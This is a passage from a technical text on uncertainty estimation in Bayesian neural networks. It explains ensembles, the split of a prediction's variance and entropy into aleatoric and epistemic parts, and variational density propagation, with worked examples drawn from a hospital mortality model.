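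*Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, uses 1,000 draws for its plots but reports that 10 give a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. Ten may be too few near a treatment threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, a patient with an estimated risk of 0.28 and s = 0.10 could easily come out above it on a second run. Reusing the same T sets of weights for every patient makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate. Extra draws also cannot correct errors in q. In the same chapter, dropout considerably understated the uncertainty in the gaps of a solar irradiance record.

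Each draw requires one forward pass, or one run of the network on the patient's data. For a network with 12,000 weights, 100 passes take roughly 1.2 million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern computer. But running 100 passes per scan through a large image network can be a serious computational burden.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the draws from q with M networks, each trained separately in the ordinary way from different random starting weights. The prediction is again the average of their probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the method to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed it as a non-Bayesian alternative. It is easy to build because it uses existing training code unchanged and needs no prior or KL term.

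Five networks, the usual number, need five times as much training, storage and prediction time as one. Predicting with them takes five passes, far fewer than the 100 that a sampled Bayesian network might use, so compared with that network they mainly need more training and storage.

Ensemble members usually converge to different solutions, so their predictions tend to differ more than those of draws from a mean-field Gaussian, which scatter around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute much of the ensembles' success to this diversity, but add that the advantage narrows when each network is properly calibrated.

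But an ensemble's spread need not match the posterior's. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for linear models with more weights than training records, where many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the fit, so their components in all other directions keep their random starting values. The ensemble's variance for a new case is therefore proportional to the variance of the starting weights, whereas the posterior's is proportional to the variance of the prior. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights doubles the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data are the same. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a partial remedy called anchored ensembling, which pulls each network toward its own random draw from the prior.

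### Splitting the variance of a yes/no outcome

Let y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. For one fixed set of weights, y has mean p and variance p(1 − p). When the weights are uncertain, p varies too. Write E for the average over draws of the weights, so that p̄ = E[p]. Because y² = y, the total variance of y is p̄ − p̄². Subtracting and adding E[p²] splits it in two:

Var(y) = (p̄ − E[p²]) + (E[p²] − p̄²) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

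The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain on average if the weights were known. The variance of p is the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the same formula for each class when there are more than two outcomes.

Here is the calculation for two patients with the same average risk, using three draws each to keep the arithmetic short.

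| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from three draws | 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.60 |
| Average risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Aleatoric part, mean of p(1 − p) | 0.2097 | 0.1583 |
| Epistemic part, variance of p | 0.0003 | 0.0517 |
| Total variance | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

The epistemic part is almost 200 times larger for Patient 2, but the totals are identical because the total depends only on the average risk. Dividing by T, as in the table, understates the epistemic part on average, by a third with three draws and by a tenth with ten. Multiplying it by T/(T − 1) corrects this, but the parts then no longer add up to p̄(1 − p̄).

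### What one outcome cannot show

A distribution over two outcomes has only one free number. Once the average risk is 0.30, the model predicts a 30% chance of death and a 70% chance of survival, however widely the draws are spread. Patients 1 and 2 therefore have the same predicted probability of death, so no single outcome can show whether the spread was right.

The spread describes how the predicted risk might change with more data. If a hospital retrained the network on many more patients like these two, Patient 1's risk should stay near 0.30, while Patient 2's could settle near 0.05 or 0.60. A doctor might therefore order another test for Patient 2, even though both patients have the same predicted chance of death today.

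The spread does matter when predicting several outcomes together. Suppose two people have Patient 2's measurements. Whichever weights are right, they apply to both people, so the probability that both die is the average of p², or 0.142. For two people with Patient 1's measurements, it is 0.090. In principle, researchers could test the spread this way, but they would need many groups of nearly identical patients, and these are scarce where epistemic uncertainty is high.

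For the same reason, total variance is a poor uncertainty score. With a yes/no outcome, it ranks patients only by how close their average risk is to 0.5, which is already clear from the risk itself.

For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, however, each network can predict both a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the means. If three draws predict stays of 4, 6 and 8 days, each with a variance of 9, the total variance is 9 + 2.7 = 11.7. Disagreement between the draws widens the predicted interval here, so researchers can check the interval's coverage against recorded stays.

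### The entropy version

Many papers measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. For a yes/no outcome it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when p = 0.5. The split is

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I

The total entropy H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy E[H(p)] is the average entropy of the individual predictions and serves as the aleatoric part. The difference, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much learning the correct weights would reduce the entropy of the outcome on average, and serves as the epistemic part. Both patients have a total entropy of 0.881 bits, but the mutual information is 0.0009 bits for Patient 1 and 0.192 bits for Patient 2.

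*JUCAL* (2026) compares high expected entropy to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. In this comparison, high mutual information would be several doctors who are each sure of a different diagnosis.

The choice between variance and entropy depends on how one scores mistakes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the best prediction's expected loss is the variance under squared error and the entropy under the logarithmic score that most classifiers use in training.

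Variance and mutual information can rank patients differently. When the spread is small, mutual information is roughly Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), in natural-log units, so the same variance gives more mutual information when the average risk p̄ is near 0 or 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses this kind of expansion to build a separate score for each class that gives rare classes more weight. Suppose two draws give one patient risks of 0.005 and 0.035, and another patient 0.26 and 0.34. The second patient's variance is about seven times larger (0.0016 against 0.0002), but the first has more mutual information (0.009 bits against 0.006). For a rare outcome like death in hospital, a paper's choice of measure can therefore change which patients it lists as most uncertain.

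### Do the two parts separate?

The equations are exact, but the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" terms are only estimates of the quantities those names describe. The aleatoric term is an average over the model's current posterior, so it can be wrong when the posterior is wrong. The table gives 0.158 for Patient 2. If the patient's true risk is 0.05, the variance that no amount of data could remove is 0.0475, and if the true risk is 0.60, it is 0.24.

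Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise this objection and others in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They also consider a model with no information about a patient, for which every risk from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The entropy split assigns 0.72 bits of its uncertainty to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 to the epistemic, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. Mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit only when half the draws give a risk of exactly 0 and half exactly 1, even though such a model gives no probability to any risk in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance. In their image experiments, estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases as the training set grew, although the images were no less ambiguous.

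On real data, the two parts also tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the paper estimates that this accounts for at most 0.45. Pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of an image's distance from the training data reduced the correlation to 0.15. Separate scores therefore seem possible, although the distance measure had been tuned to the type of image corruption in the test and lost its advantage when the corruption became more severe.

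Using a small ensemble also limits how the uncertainty can be split, for purely arithmetical reasons. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N draws, the aleatoric and epistemic parts constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits. For example, if five networks predict an average risk of 0.02, they disagree most when one predicts 0.10 and the other four predict zero. This gives 0.094 bits of expected entropy (the aleatoric part) and 0.048 bits of mutual information (the epistemic part). The epistemic part therefore cannot exceed about a third of the total, even if the full posterior would make it much larger. This matters in intensive care data, where most patients survive and many predicted risks are low. Adding networks loosens the constraint, and in the paper's experiments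 the epistemic share rose with ensemble size.

In medical images, a single cause can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that poor image quality adds noise, which is aleatoric, but can also make a scan unlike the training data, which causes ensemble members to disagree. It concludes that variance, entropy and mutual information cannot easily be assigned to one kind of uncertainty or the other.

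Young questions the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In a simple example, all the training data come from one group, and the outcome in another group depends on a fact those data carry no information about. A clinical equivalent would be a model trained only on adults and applied to newborns whose risks depend on something absent from adult records. Adding more adults to the training set would leave the mutual information at 1 bit, but adding a single newborn's record would remove it, so whether more data reduces the uncertainty depends on which data are added.

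Ensembles can miss this uncertainty. Young trained eight networks to give the best average prediction over many simulated versions of a similar problem. The true mutual information was 0.53 bits, but with longer training the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, because every network learned the same hedged prediction. That prediction is correct on average, so it would pass any calibration test.

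Mutual information can be useful even to critics of the aleatoric–epistemic split. Bickford Smith and colleagues want researchers to replace the split with a view that starts from the decision a prediction serves. They treat the two entropy terms as estimates of how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave and remove, and show that these estimates can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. But in their tests on simple models, mutual information was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the weights. This would explain why choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts the split as a working tool but acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated. It uses mutual information for its conceptual basis and its success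 in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs.

Given these arguments, it is reasonable to use the epistemic part as a score for finding patients whose predicted risk might change, provided that someone tests how well it finds them. But the arguments do not justify telling a clinician that three quarters of Patient 2's uncertainty is irreducible.

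## Passing means and variances through the network

Monte Carlo prediction measures the spread of a patient's risk by running the network many times with different weights. Variational density propagation (VDP) runs the network once, on distributions instead of single numbers. Each layer combines the mean and covariance matrix of its inputs with the means and variances of its weights to produce the mean and covariance matrix of its outputs. A covariance matrix has the variance of each value on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of values elsewhere. At the last layer, the mean is the predicted risk and the diagonal gives the predictive variance.

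Dera and colleagues published the method for image networks in 2019. Their 2021 paper, *PremiUm-CNN*, added rules for more kinds of layers and a second way of handling nonlinear functions. It uses tools from sequential Bayesian estimation, a branch of engineering that tracks the uncertain state of a changing system.

### One rule for each kind of layer

A unit in the first layer computes z = wᵀx + b, where x holds the patient's measurements, w the unit's weights and b a constant called the bias. The measurements are fixed, so only w and b vary. If w has mean m and covariance Σ_w, and b has mean μ_b and variance σ_b², then

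μ_z = mᵀx + μ_b

σ_z² = xᵀ Σ_w x + σ_b²

If the weights are independent, xᵀ Σ_w x is the sum of the squared inputs, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. Both formulas are exact. Epifano and colleagues write the method out for a fully connected network like their mortality model. They assume that the weights of different units are uncorrelated, so the covariance between any two units in this layer is zero.

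Image networks usually begin with a convolutional layer, which applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of the image. Dera and colleagues list the patches as the rows of a matrix X. Multiplying X by the kernel's weights then gives the outputs at all positions together:

μ_z = X m

Σ_z = X Σ_w Xᵀ

The outputs of a convolutional layer covary because every position uses the same kernel. If one of the kernel's weights is too high, it is too high everywhere in the image.

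The outputs then go through a nonlinear activation function ψ. There is no general formula for the mean and covariance of ψ(z), so VDP replaces the curve with its tangent at the mean, ψ(z) ≈ ψ(μ_z) + ψ′(μ_z)(z − μ_z). This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives

E(g_i) ≈ ψ(μ_i)

Var(g_i) ≈ ψ′(μ_i)² Var(z_i)

Cov(g_i, g_j) ≈ ψ′(μ_i) ψ′(μ_j) Cov(z_i, z_j)

where g is the output of the activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 above zero and 0 below it. A unit with a positive mean therefore keeps its mean and variance, while a unit with a negative mean gets zero for both, however large its variance was.

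Max-pooling shrinks a grid of outputs by keeping only the largest value in each small window. For each window, VDP keeps the position with the largest mean, along with that position's row and column in the covariance matrix. It ignores the possibility that another position would have the largest value under different weights.

From the second layer on, the inputs are uncertain too. Call them a, with mean μ_a and covariance Σ_a, and let unit i have weights with mean m_i and covariance Σ_i. Leaving out the bias, which just adds its own mean and variance, its output f_i = w_iᵀa has

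E(f_i) = m_iᵀ μ_a

Var(f_i) = tr(Σ_i Σ_a) + m_iᵀ Σ_a m_i + μ_aᵀ Σ_i μ_a

Cov(f_i, f_j) = m_iᵀ Σ_a m_j

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The variance formula is easiest to follow with one weight and one input. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

Var(wa) = (m² + σ_w²)(μ² + σ_a²) − m²μ² = σ_w²σ_a² + m²σ_a² + μ²σ_w²

The term m²σ_a² is the uncertainty from earlier layers, scaled by the squared mean weight. The term μ²σ_w² comes from uncertainty in the layer's own weight, and σ_w²σ_a² arises because the weight and the input both vary. The formula requires the weights to be independent of the inputs, which holds because q treats the weights of different layers as independent. Units in this layer covary even if their weights are independent, because they share uncertain inputs. Later convolutional layers follow the same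 rule, with each patch in place of a.

Batch normalisation keeps values on a similar scale during training. It subtracts the average over a batch of records, divides by the batch's standard deviation, multiplies by a constant γ and adds another constant. VDP treats all of these numbers as fixed, so the operation is linear and multiplies each variance by γ²/(s² + ε), where s² is the batch variance and the small number ε prevents division by zero.

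A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, giving x + F(x). For an input with mean μ and covariance Σ, the first-order rule gives an output mean of μ + F(μ) and an output covariance of JΣJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Dera and colleagues replaced J with the identity matrix in their 18-layer network with skip connections. Taken literally, this means that the covariance passes through the block unchanged, unaffected by the block's layers or the uncertainty in their weights.

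Finally, the softmax function turns the scores f into probabilities p. Its Jacobian has p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, and the rule is

μ_y ≈ softmax(μ_f)

Σ_y ≈ J Σ_f Jᵀ

With two outcomes, the variance of the predicted risk p is [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the difference between the two scores. A standard deviation of 1 in that difference therefore gives the risk a standard deviation of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This factor alone makes the predictive variance tend to peak near a risk of 50%, where a classifier makes most of its mistakes.

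### One neuron by hand

An example network has two inputs, one hidden ReLU unit and one output, without biases. For one patient, the inputs are 1 and 2. The hidden unit's weights have means of 0.5 and 0.25, each with a variance of 0.04, and the output weight has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.05. The logit is the score that enters the sigmoid.

| Step | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sum | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.04 × 1² + 0.04 × 2² = 0.20 |
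| After ReLU | 1.0 | 1² × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Logit | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.8² × 0.20 + 1.0² × 0.05 = 0.188 |
| Risk | sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69 | (0.69 × 0.31)² × 0.188 = 0.0086 |

The result is a risk of 0.69 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The hidden unit's weights contribute 0.128 of the logit's variance of 0.188, the output weight contributes 0.05, and their interaction contributes the remaining 0.01.

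For a patient with more extreme measurements, such as inputs of 2 and 4, the variance of the logit is four times as large, at 0.752. The standard deviation of the risk rises only to 0.12, because the risk is 0.83 and the sigmoid is flatter there.

An ordinary network with its weights set to these means would also predict 0.69. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that the variance never affects the mean under the first-order rule. VDP's prediction therefore differs from the average prediction over the weights, which Monte Carlo sampling estimates. If the logit is normally distributed, that average is about 0.683, so the difference here is small.

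### The training loss

VDP could in principle take any trained q and propagate it, but Dera and colleagues also use the propagated mean and covariance in training. Their objective has the form of the ELBO. For the fit term, they write the outcome as a vector y, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and treat it as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y. Apart from a constant, each record contributes

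−½ log|Σ_y| − ½ (y − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (y − μ_y)

where |Σ_y| is the determinant. In the 2019 version, Dera and colleagues used the scores of the last linear layer here instead of the softmax probabilities. Both versions average the expression over M Monte Carlo samples. Angelini, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023), in *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning*, drop the samples and compute the whole objective by formula.

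In the softmax version, the probabilities always add up to one, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. An implementation has to add a small constant to the diagonal or, as Angelini and colleagues do, keep only the variances.

The loss also affects what the predictive variance means. For a single output with error e and variance s², each record adds ½ log s² + e²/(2s²) to the loss. For the patient above, with a risk of 0.69 and a variance of 0.0086, this term is 3.2 if the patient dies and 25.3 if the patient survives. Increasing the variance to 0.05 would reduce these values to −0.5 and 3.3. For a fixed mean, the average loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared error. If 69% of such patients die, the average squared error is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, which is the aleatoric variance of a yes/no outcome with that risk.

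Training can therefore widen the weight distributions to account for variation among patients with the same inputs. More data shrink this spread under the standard ELBO, but the VDP loss would still favour a variance of 0.214 after adding ten thousand patients with the same mixture of outcomes. The resulting predictive variance is thus not purely epistemic, even though VDP computes it entirely from the spread of the weights. Epifano and colleagues use the same loss for their mortality model.

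Schodt, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks*, deliberately adopt a loss of this form. They reinterpret the weight variances as representing the total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic, so small networks don't need an extra output for the noise. They argue that many users only need the total. A hospital that refers every uncertain case to a doctor may not need to know the source of the uncertainty, but a hospital deciding whether to collect more data would.

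### One variance per kernel

The KL term depends on the family of distributions chosen for the weights. Dera and colleagues objected to the mean-field Gaussian because it makes the weights within a kernel independent. They chose the tensor normal distribution, a normal distribution for multidimensional arrays. A kernel's three dimensions are height, width and depth, where depth is the number of input channels. The covariance matrix of its weights is the Kronecker product of three small matrices, one per dimension, so the covariance of two weights is the product of one entry from each matrix.

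The three small matrices have far fewer parameters than an unrestricted covariance matrix. A 5 × 5 kernel with a depth of 32 has 800 weights, so its unrestricted covariance matrix has 320,400 distinct entries. The three small matrices have 15, 15 and 528, or 558 in total.

For training, however, Dera and colleagues simplify further by making each of the three matrices a multiple of the identity. Their scale factors multiply to give a single variance, shared by every weight in the kernel. In a fully connected layer, each output unit has one variance for all its weights. The resulting family lacks the correlations that motivated the tensor normal and is narrower than the mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own variance. The KL term is the earlier single-weight formula summed over all the weights.

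The advantage of this method is that it adds few parameters. Dera and colleagues give the example of a network with six convolutional layers of 32 kernels each, 5 × 5 in size, and one fully connected layer with ten outputs. They count 25,280 weights and 6 × 32 + 10 = 202 extra parameters, an increase of 0.8%, whereas a mean-field Gaussian would double the number of parameters. However, they leave out the depth of the kernels. Each kernel spans 32 channels from the second layer on, so for a greyscale image the total is about 149,000 weights and the increase is closer to 0.1%. The KL term that Epifano and colleagues give also has one variance per unit, which would mean about 220 variances for the roughly 12,000 weights of the mortality network.

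### Sigma points instead of a tangent

A tangent is a poor substitute for a curve if the input varies over a range where the slope changes, and the errors can build up over many layers. The 2021 paper therefore offers an alternative called unscented VDP. It uses the unscented transformation, best known from the unscented Kalman filter. To pass d values with mean μ and covariance Σ through an activation function, it does the following:

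1. Compute a matrix square root of dΣ, meaning a matrix S with SᵀS = dΣ.
2. Form 2d sigma points by adding each row of S to μ and subtracting each row from μ.
3. Apply the activation function to every point.
4. Take the average of the 2d results as the new mean, and the average product of their deviations from it as the new covariance.

Each row of S appears in only two of the 2d points, and the factor d compensates for this, so the points have exactly the mean and covariance of the original distribution.

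For the hidden unit above, d is 1 and the points are 1 ± 0.447. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the result matches the tangent rule's. With a mean of 0.2 and the same variance, the points would be 0.647 and −0.247. The ReLU would set the second to zero, giving a mean of 0.324 and a variance of 0.105, whereas the tangent rule would leave both at 0.2. Sigma points therefore allow the input variance to affect the output mean, unlike the tangent rule.

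Once a square root of the covariance is chosen, the mean and covariance determine the points, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer, unlike with Monte Carlo draws. But the number of points grows with the size of the layer. On MNIST, where each kernel produces a 24 × 24 grid of outputs, there are 1,152 points per kernel.

### Run times

Dera and colleagues report a large difference in timings, although they describe the computation required by both versions as comparable to that of an ordinary network. The table gives milliseconds per image, or per image patch for the two sets of radar images.

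| Data | First-order VDP | Unscented VDP | Sampling networks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 | 26 | 0.3 (Bayes by Backprop) | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 115 | 10 (Bayes by Backprop for images), 8 (dropout) | not given |
| Flevoland radar | 19 | 28 | not given | 10 |
| Oberpfaffenhofen radar | 18 | 25 | not given | 3 |

First-order VDP was 60 times slower than the ordinary network on MNIST and about twice as slow on the Flevoland images. Much of the slowdown probably comes from the covariance matrices. A 24 × 24 grid has 576 values, so its covariance matrix has 331,776 entries, and the MNIST network has 32 such matrices after its first layer.

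How the speed of VDP compares with that of sampling depends on the number of sampled passes, which Dera and colleagues do not state. On MNIST, Bayes by Backprop took only 1.5 times as long as the ordinary network, too little time for dozens of passes, so the figure probably describes one pass or very few. If it describes one, a single pass of first-order VDP would take as long as 40 sampled passes on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. Sampling with ten passes would then be four times as fast as VDP on MNIST but half as fast on CIFAR-10, and with 100 passes it would be slower on both.

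Speed is hardly a reason to choose either method for a model with 12 clinical inputs. The largest covariance matrix in Epifano and colleagues' network is only 94 × 94, and 100 sampled passes also take little compute. A more relevant advantage of VDP is that it gives the same prediction for the same patient every time, so sampling error can't affect predictions near a treatment threshold.

### Earlier and parallel methods

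Wieczorek and colleagues trace the idea of propagating distributions by formula to Frey and Hinton, who derived rules for normally distributed inputs. In 2015, Hernández-Lobato and Adams proposed probabilistic backpropagation, the version for uncertain weights that drew the most attention. It propagates a mean and a variance for each unit, without covariances. After each training record, it updates a normal distribution over the weights to approximate the new posterior. Dera and colleagues note that this kind of update is sensitive to the order of the records, and that the original method handled only ReLU units and continuous outcomes.

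Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, propagated full covariance matrices a year before VDP. Their method, deterministic variational inference (DVI), handles linear layers in the same way but does not use a tangent for the activation function. A unit in a wide layer adds up many weakly correlated terms, so by the central limit theorem its input should be roughly normal. For a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ReLU's output has an exact mean and variance:

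E = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Var = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − E²

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For the unit whose input has mean 0.2 and variance 0.2, the formulas give an output mean of 0.296 and variance of 0.106, close to the sigma-point values. The covariance between two ReLU units has no such simple formula, so Wu and colleagues approximate it by its limiting form for large means plus a correction that shrinks as the means move away from zero.

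DVI also treats noise in the outcomes differently from VDP. For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, the network outputs a prediction and the logarithm of the noise variance, ℓ. The total variance is the propagated variance of the prediction plus exp(E(ℓ) + Var(ℓ)/2), so the epistemic and aleatoric parts remain separate. The expected log-likelihood also has a formula, so training has no sampling noise.

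Wu and colleagues compared DVI with training on ten weight samples per step, using small networks with one hidden layer on nine standard regression datasets. DVI had a higher likelihood on held-out data for seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. Its computation grows with the cube of the layer's width, compared with the square for sampling. On their hardware, DVI took about as long as 300 sampled passes. A diagonal version that ignores covariances took about as long as one pass and kept most of the improvement.

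In *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021) reintroduced random sampling to VDP, but only at the activation functions. They draw values from the normal distribution that enters each activation function, apply the function and pass on the sample mean and covariance. All other layers follow the VDP rules. They did this to handle strongly curved activation functions, which a tangent may approximate poorly. They used 1,000 draws on MNIST and found that about twice as many draws as there are values in a grid works well, which is also the number of sigma points in unscented VDP.

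The methods so far train networks by either gradient descent or record-by-record updates. Nguyen and Goulet (2021), in *Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, propagate means and variances forward much as VDP does, approximating each activation function by its tangent. When the outcome is observed, they use the exact formulas for conditional normal distributions, with no gradient descent, to update the means and variances of the hidden units and weights layer by layer from the output back. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar approach to networks that keep learning while in use. It treats propagation as the prediction step of a Bayesian filter and retains the covariances between weights.

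### Variances without covariances

Dropping the covariances makes propagation much cheaper. A layer with 94 units has 94 variances but 4,371 covariances. With independent weights and inputs, the rule for a linear layer reduces to a sum over inputs h:

Var(f_i) = Σ_h (σ_w,h² σ_a,h² + μ_a,h² σ_w,h² + m_h² σ_a,h²)

Angelini and colleagues use this version of VDP and give each weight its own mean and variance, so their q is a true mean-field Gaussian. They designed their method to learn several tasks in sequence. The distribution learned on one task becomes the prior for the next, so the KL term penalises changes to what the network has already learned. They also weight the KL term by a factor τ, which works like the β described earlier.

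*Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (Schmitt and Roth, 2021) reduces both the parameters and the computation. The weight from input j to unit i has mean m_ij and variance α_j m_ij², so the variances add only one parameter per input, α_j. For the mortality network's connection from 93 units to 94, a mean-field Gaussian needs 8,742 variance parameters, while this method needs 93. Propagating a mean and variance through a linear layer normally takes three matrix multiplications, compared with one in an ordinary network. Here it takes two, because the weight variances don't need a separate matrix. At ReLU units, the method uses the exact formulas above. Schodt and colleagues derive similar formulas for leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero.

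### Recent methods

Newer work has tried to improve the rule for activation functions, extend propagation to larger networks or keep more than two moments. According to *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), earlier covariance rules work only for particular activation functions. Its method, CovProp, writes the covariance of two activated units as a power series in the correlation between their inputs, and adding terms can make the result more accurate. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) derives exact means and covariances for networks with skip connections and five kinds of activation function, including ReLU and its smooth relative GELU. Both methods still replace the distribution after each layer with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

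Full covariances take too much memory to store for large networks. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that storing them for a typical transformer, the type of network behind current language models, would take between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the memory of an ordinary pass. Their method propagates only variances, starting from a mean-field Gaussian trained with IVON. It uses exact formulas at the activation functions and a new rule for layer normalisation, which rescales values by their spread within one record. The first-order rule computes that spread from the means alone, whereas the new rule adds the average propagated variance, multiplied by 1 − 1/D for D values. Because errors accumulate with depth, the method also multiplies the variances at key layers by constants fitted on held-out data. At the output, it samples only the scores, which takes almost no computation.

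The whole calculation takes two to three times as long as one ordinary pass. Wieczorek and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by measuring the share of images a transformer could classify with a 1% error rate if it declined the rest. The calculation reached 56.9%. Averaging four sampled passes took longer and reached 56.0%, while a single pass with every weight at its mean reached 52.8%. An earlier method that used the first-order rule throughout reached 51.3%, no better than ignoring the weight variances. That method propagated variances only after training, so its result does not directly apply to VDP, which also propagates them during training.

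*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) propagates the entire distribution. The characteristic function of a random quantity z is the average of e^(itz) as a function of t, and it determines the distribution of z. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions, so weighted inputs can be added by multiplying theirs. Another formula gives the characteristic function after a ReLU, and an inverse Fourier transform recovers the probability density of the output.

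A single hidden unit shows the difference from VDP. If its input has mean 0.2 and variance 0.2, there is a 33% chance that the input is negative and the output is therefore exactly zero. A characteristic function can represent this concentration at zero, which a mean and variance cannot. The method also allows weight distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. However, it is exact only for one layer of independent ReLU units followed by fixed output weights. In a deeper network, it covers only the last hidden layer, though ordinary layers below can be trained together with it. For many common types of outcome, training needs no inverse transform, and Thompson and colleagues report that the method often requires only modestly more computation than training an ordinary network.

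## Where the propagated variance goes wrong

VDP approximates activation functions and the final softmax by their tangents. These approximations are accurate as long as the input rarely takes values where the function's slope differs from the tangent's. Otherwise the errors can be large, as a few single-unit cases with exact answers show.

### Units near zero

Suppose the sum that enters a ReLU unit has mean −0.1 and variance 1. The slope at −0.1 is zero, so the tangent rule gives the output a mean of 0 and a variance of 0. But the sum is positive for 46% of draws of the weights, and the exact mean and variance are 0.35 and 0.30. With a mean of +0.1, the slope is 1 and the rule gives 0.1 and 1, while the exact values are 0.45 and 0.38. A small change in a patient's measurements can therefore make the computed variance jump between zero and its full value while the true variance changes little.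 The rule works well when the mean is further from zero. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, it gives 2 and 1, and the exact values are 2.01 and 0.96.

Dera and colleagues argue that a first-order rule may be satisfactory for ReLU units because they are piecewise linear. This holds when a unit's input keeps the same sign under nearly all plausible weights. Sigma points, their alternative to the first-order rule, can be more accurate when the input is near zero. For a unit whose input has mean −0.1 and variance 1, the sigma points are 0.9 and −1.1. They give an output mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.20, which are much closer to the true values than the first-order estimates are.

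But the sigma-point result depends on the size of the layer. In a layer of 576 independent units, each unit departs from its mean in only two of the 1,152 sigma points, by 24 standard deviations each time. The same unit then gets a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.50. Correlations between units would change these numbers. The usual accuracy guarantees for sigma points rely on Taylor expansions, and a ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero.

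### Variances that no probability can have

Take a sigmoid whose logit has mean 0 and variance 100. The slope at zero is 0.25, so the tangent rule gives the risk a variance of 0.25² × 100 = 6.25. No quantity between 0 and 1 can vary that much. Since p² is never larger than p in that range,

Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]² ≤ E[p](1 − E[p]) ≤ 0.25

The variance of the risk can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches only if half of the draws give a risk of 0 and the other half a risk of 1. The tangent approximation can give a larger variance because the line continues above 1 and below 0, while the sigmoid levels off. The table compares the variances from the tangent and the sigmoid for a normally distributed logit with mean 0.

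| Standard deviation of the logit | Variance of the risk, tangent rule | Variance of the risk, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 0.21 |

At low risks, the rule instead underestimates the variance. With a logit mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, it gives a risk of 0.018 with a variance of 0.0012. The exact mean is 0.068 and the exact variance is 0.016, about 13 times as large, because the sigmoid gets steeper to the right of −4. Many intensive care predictions fall in this low range.

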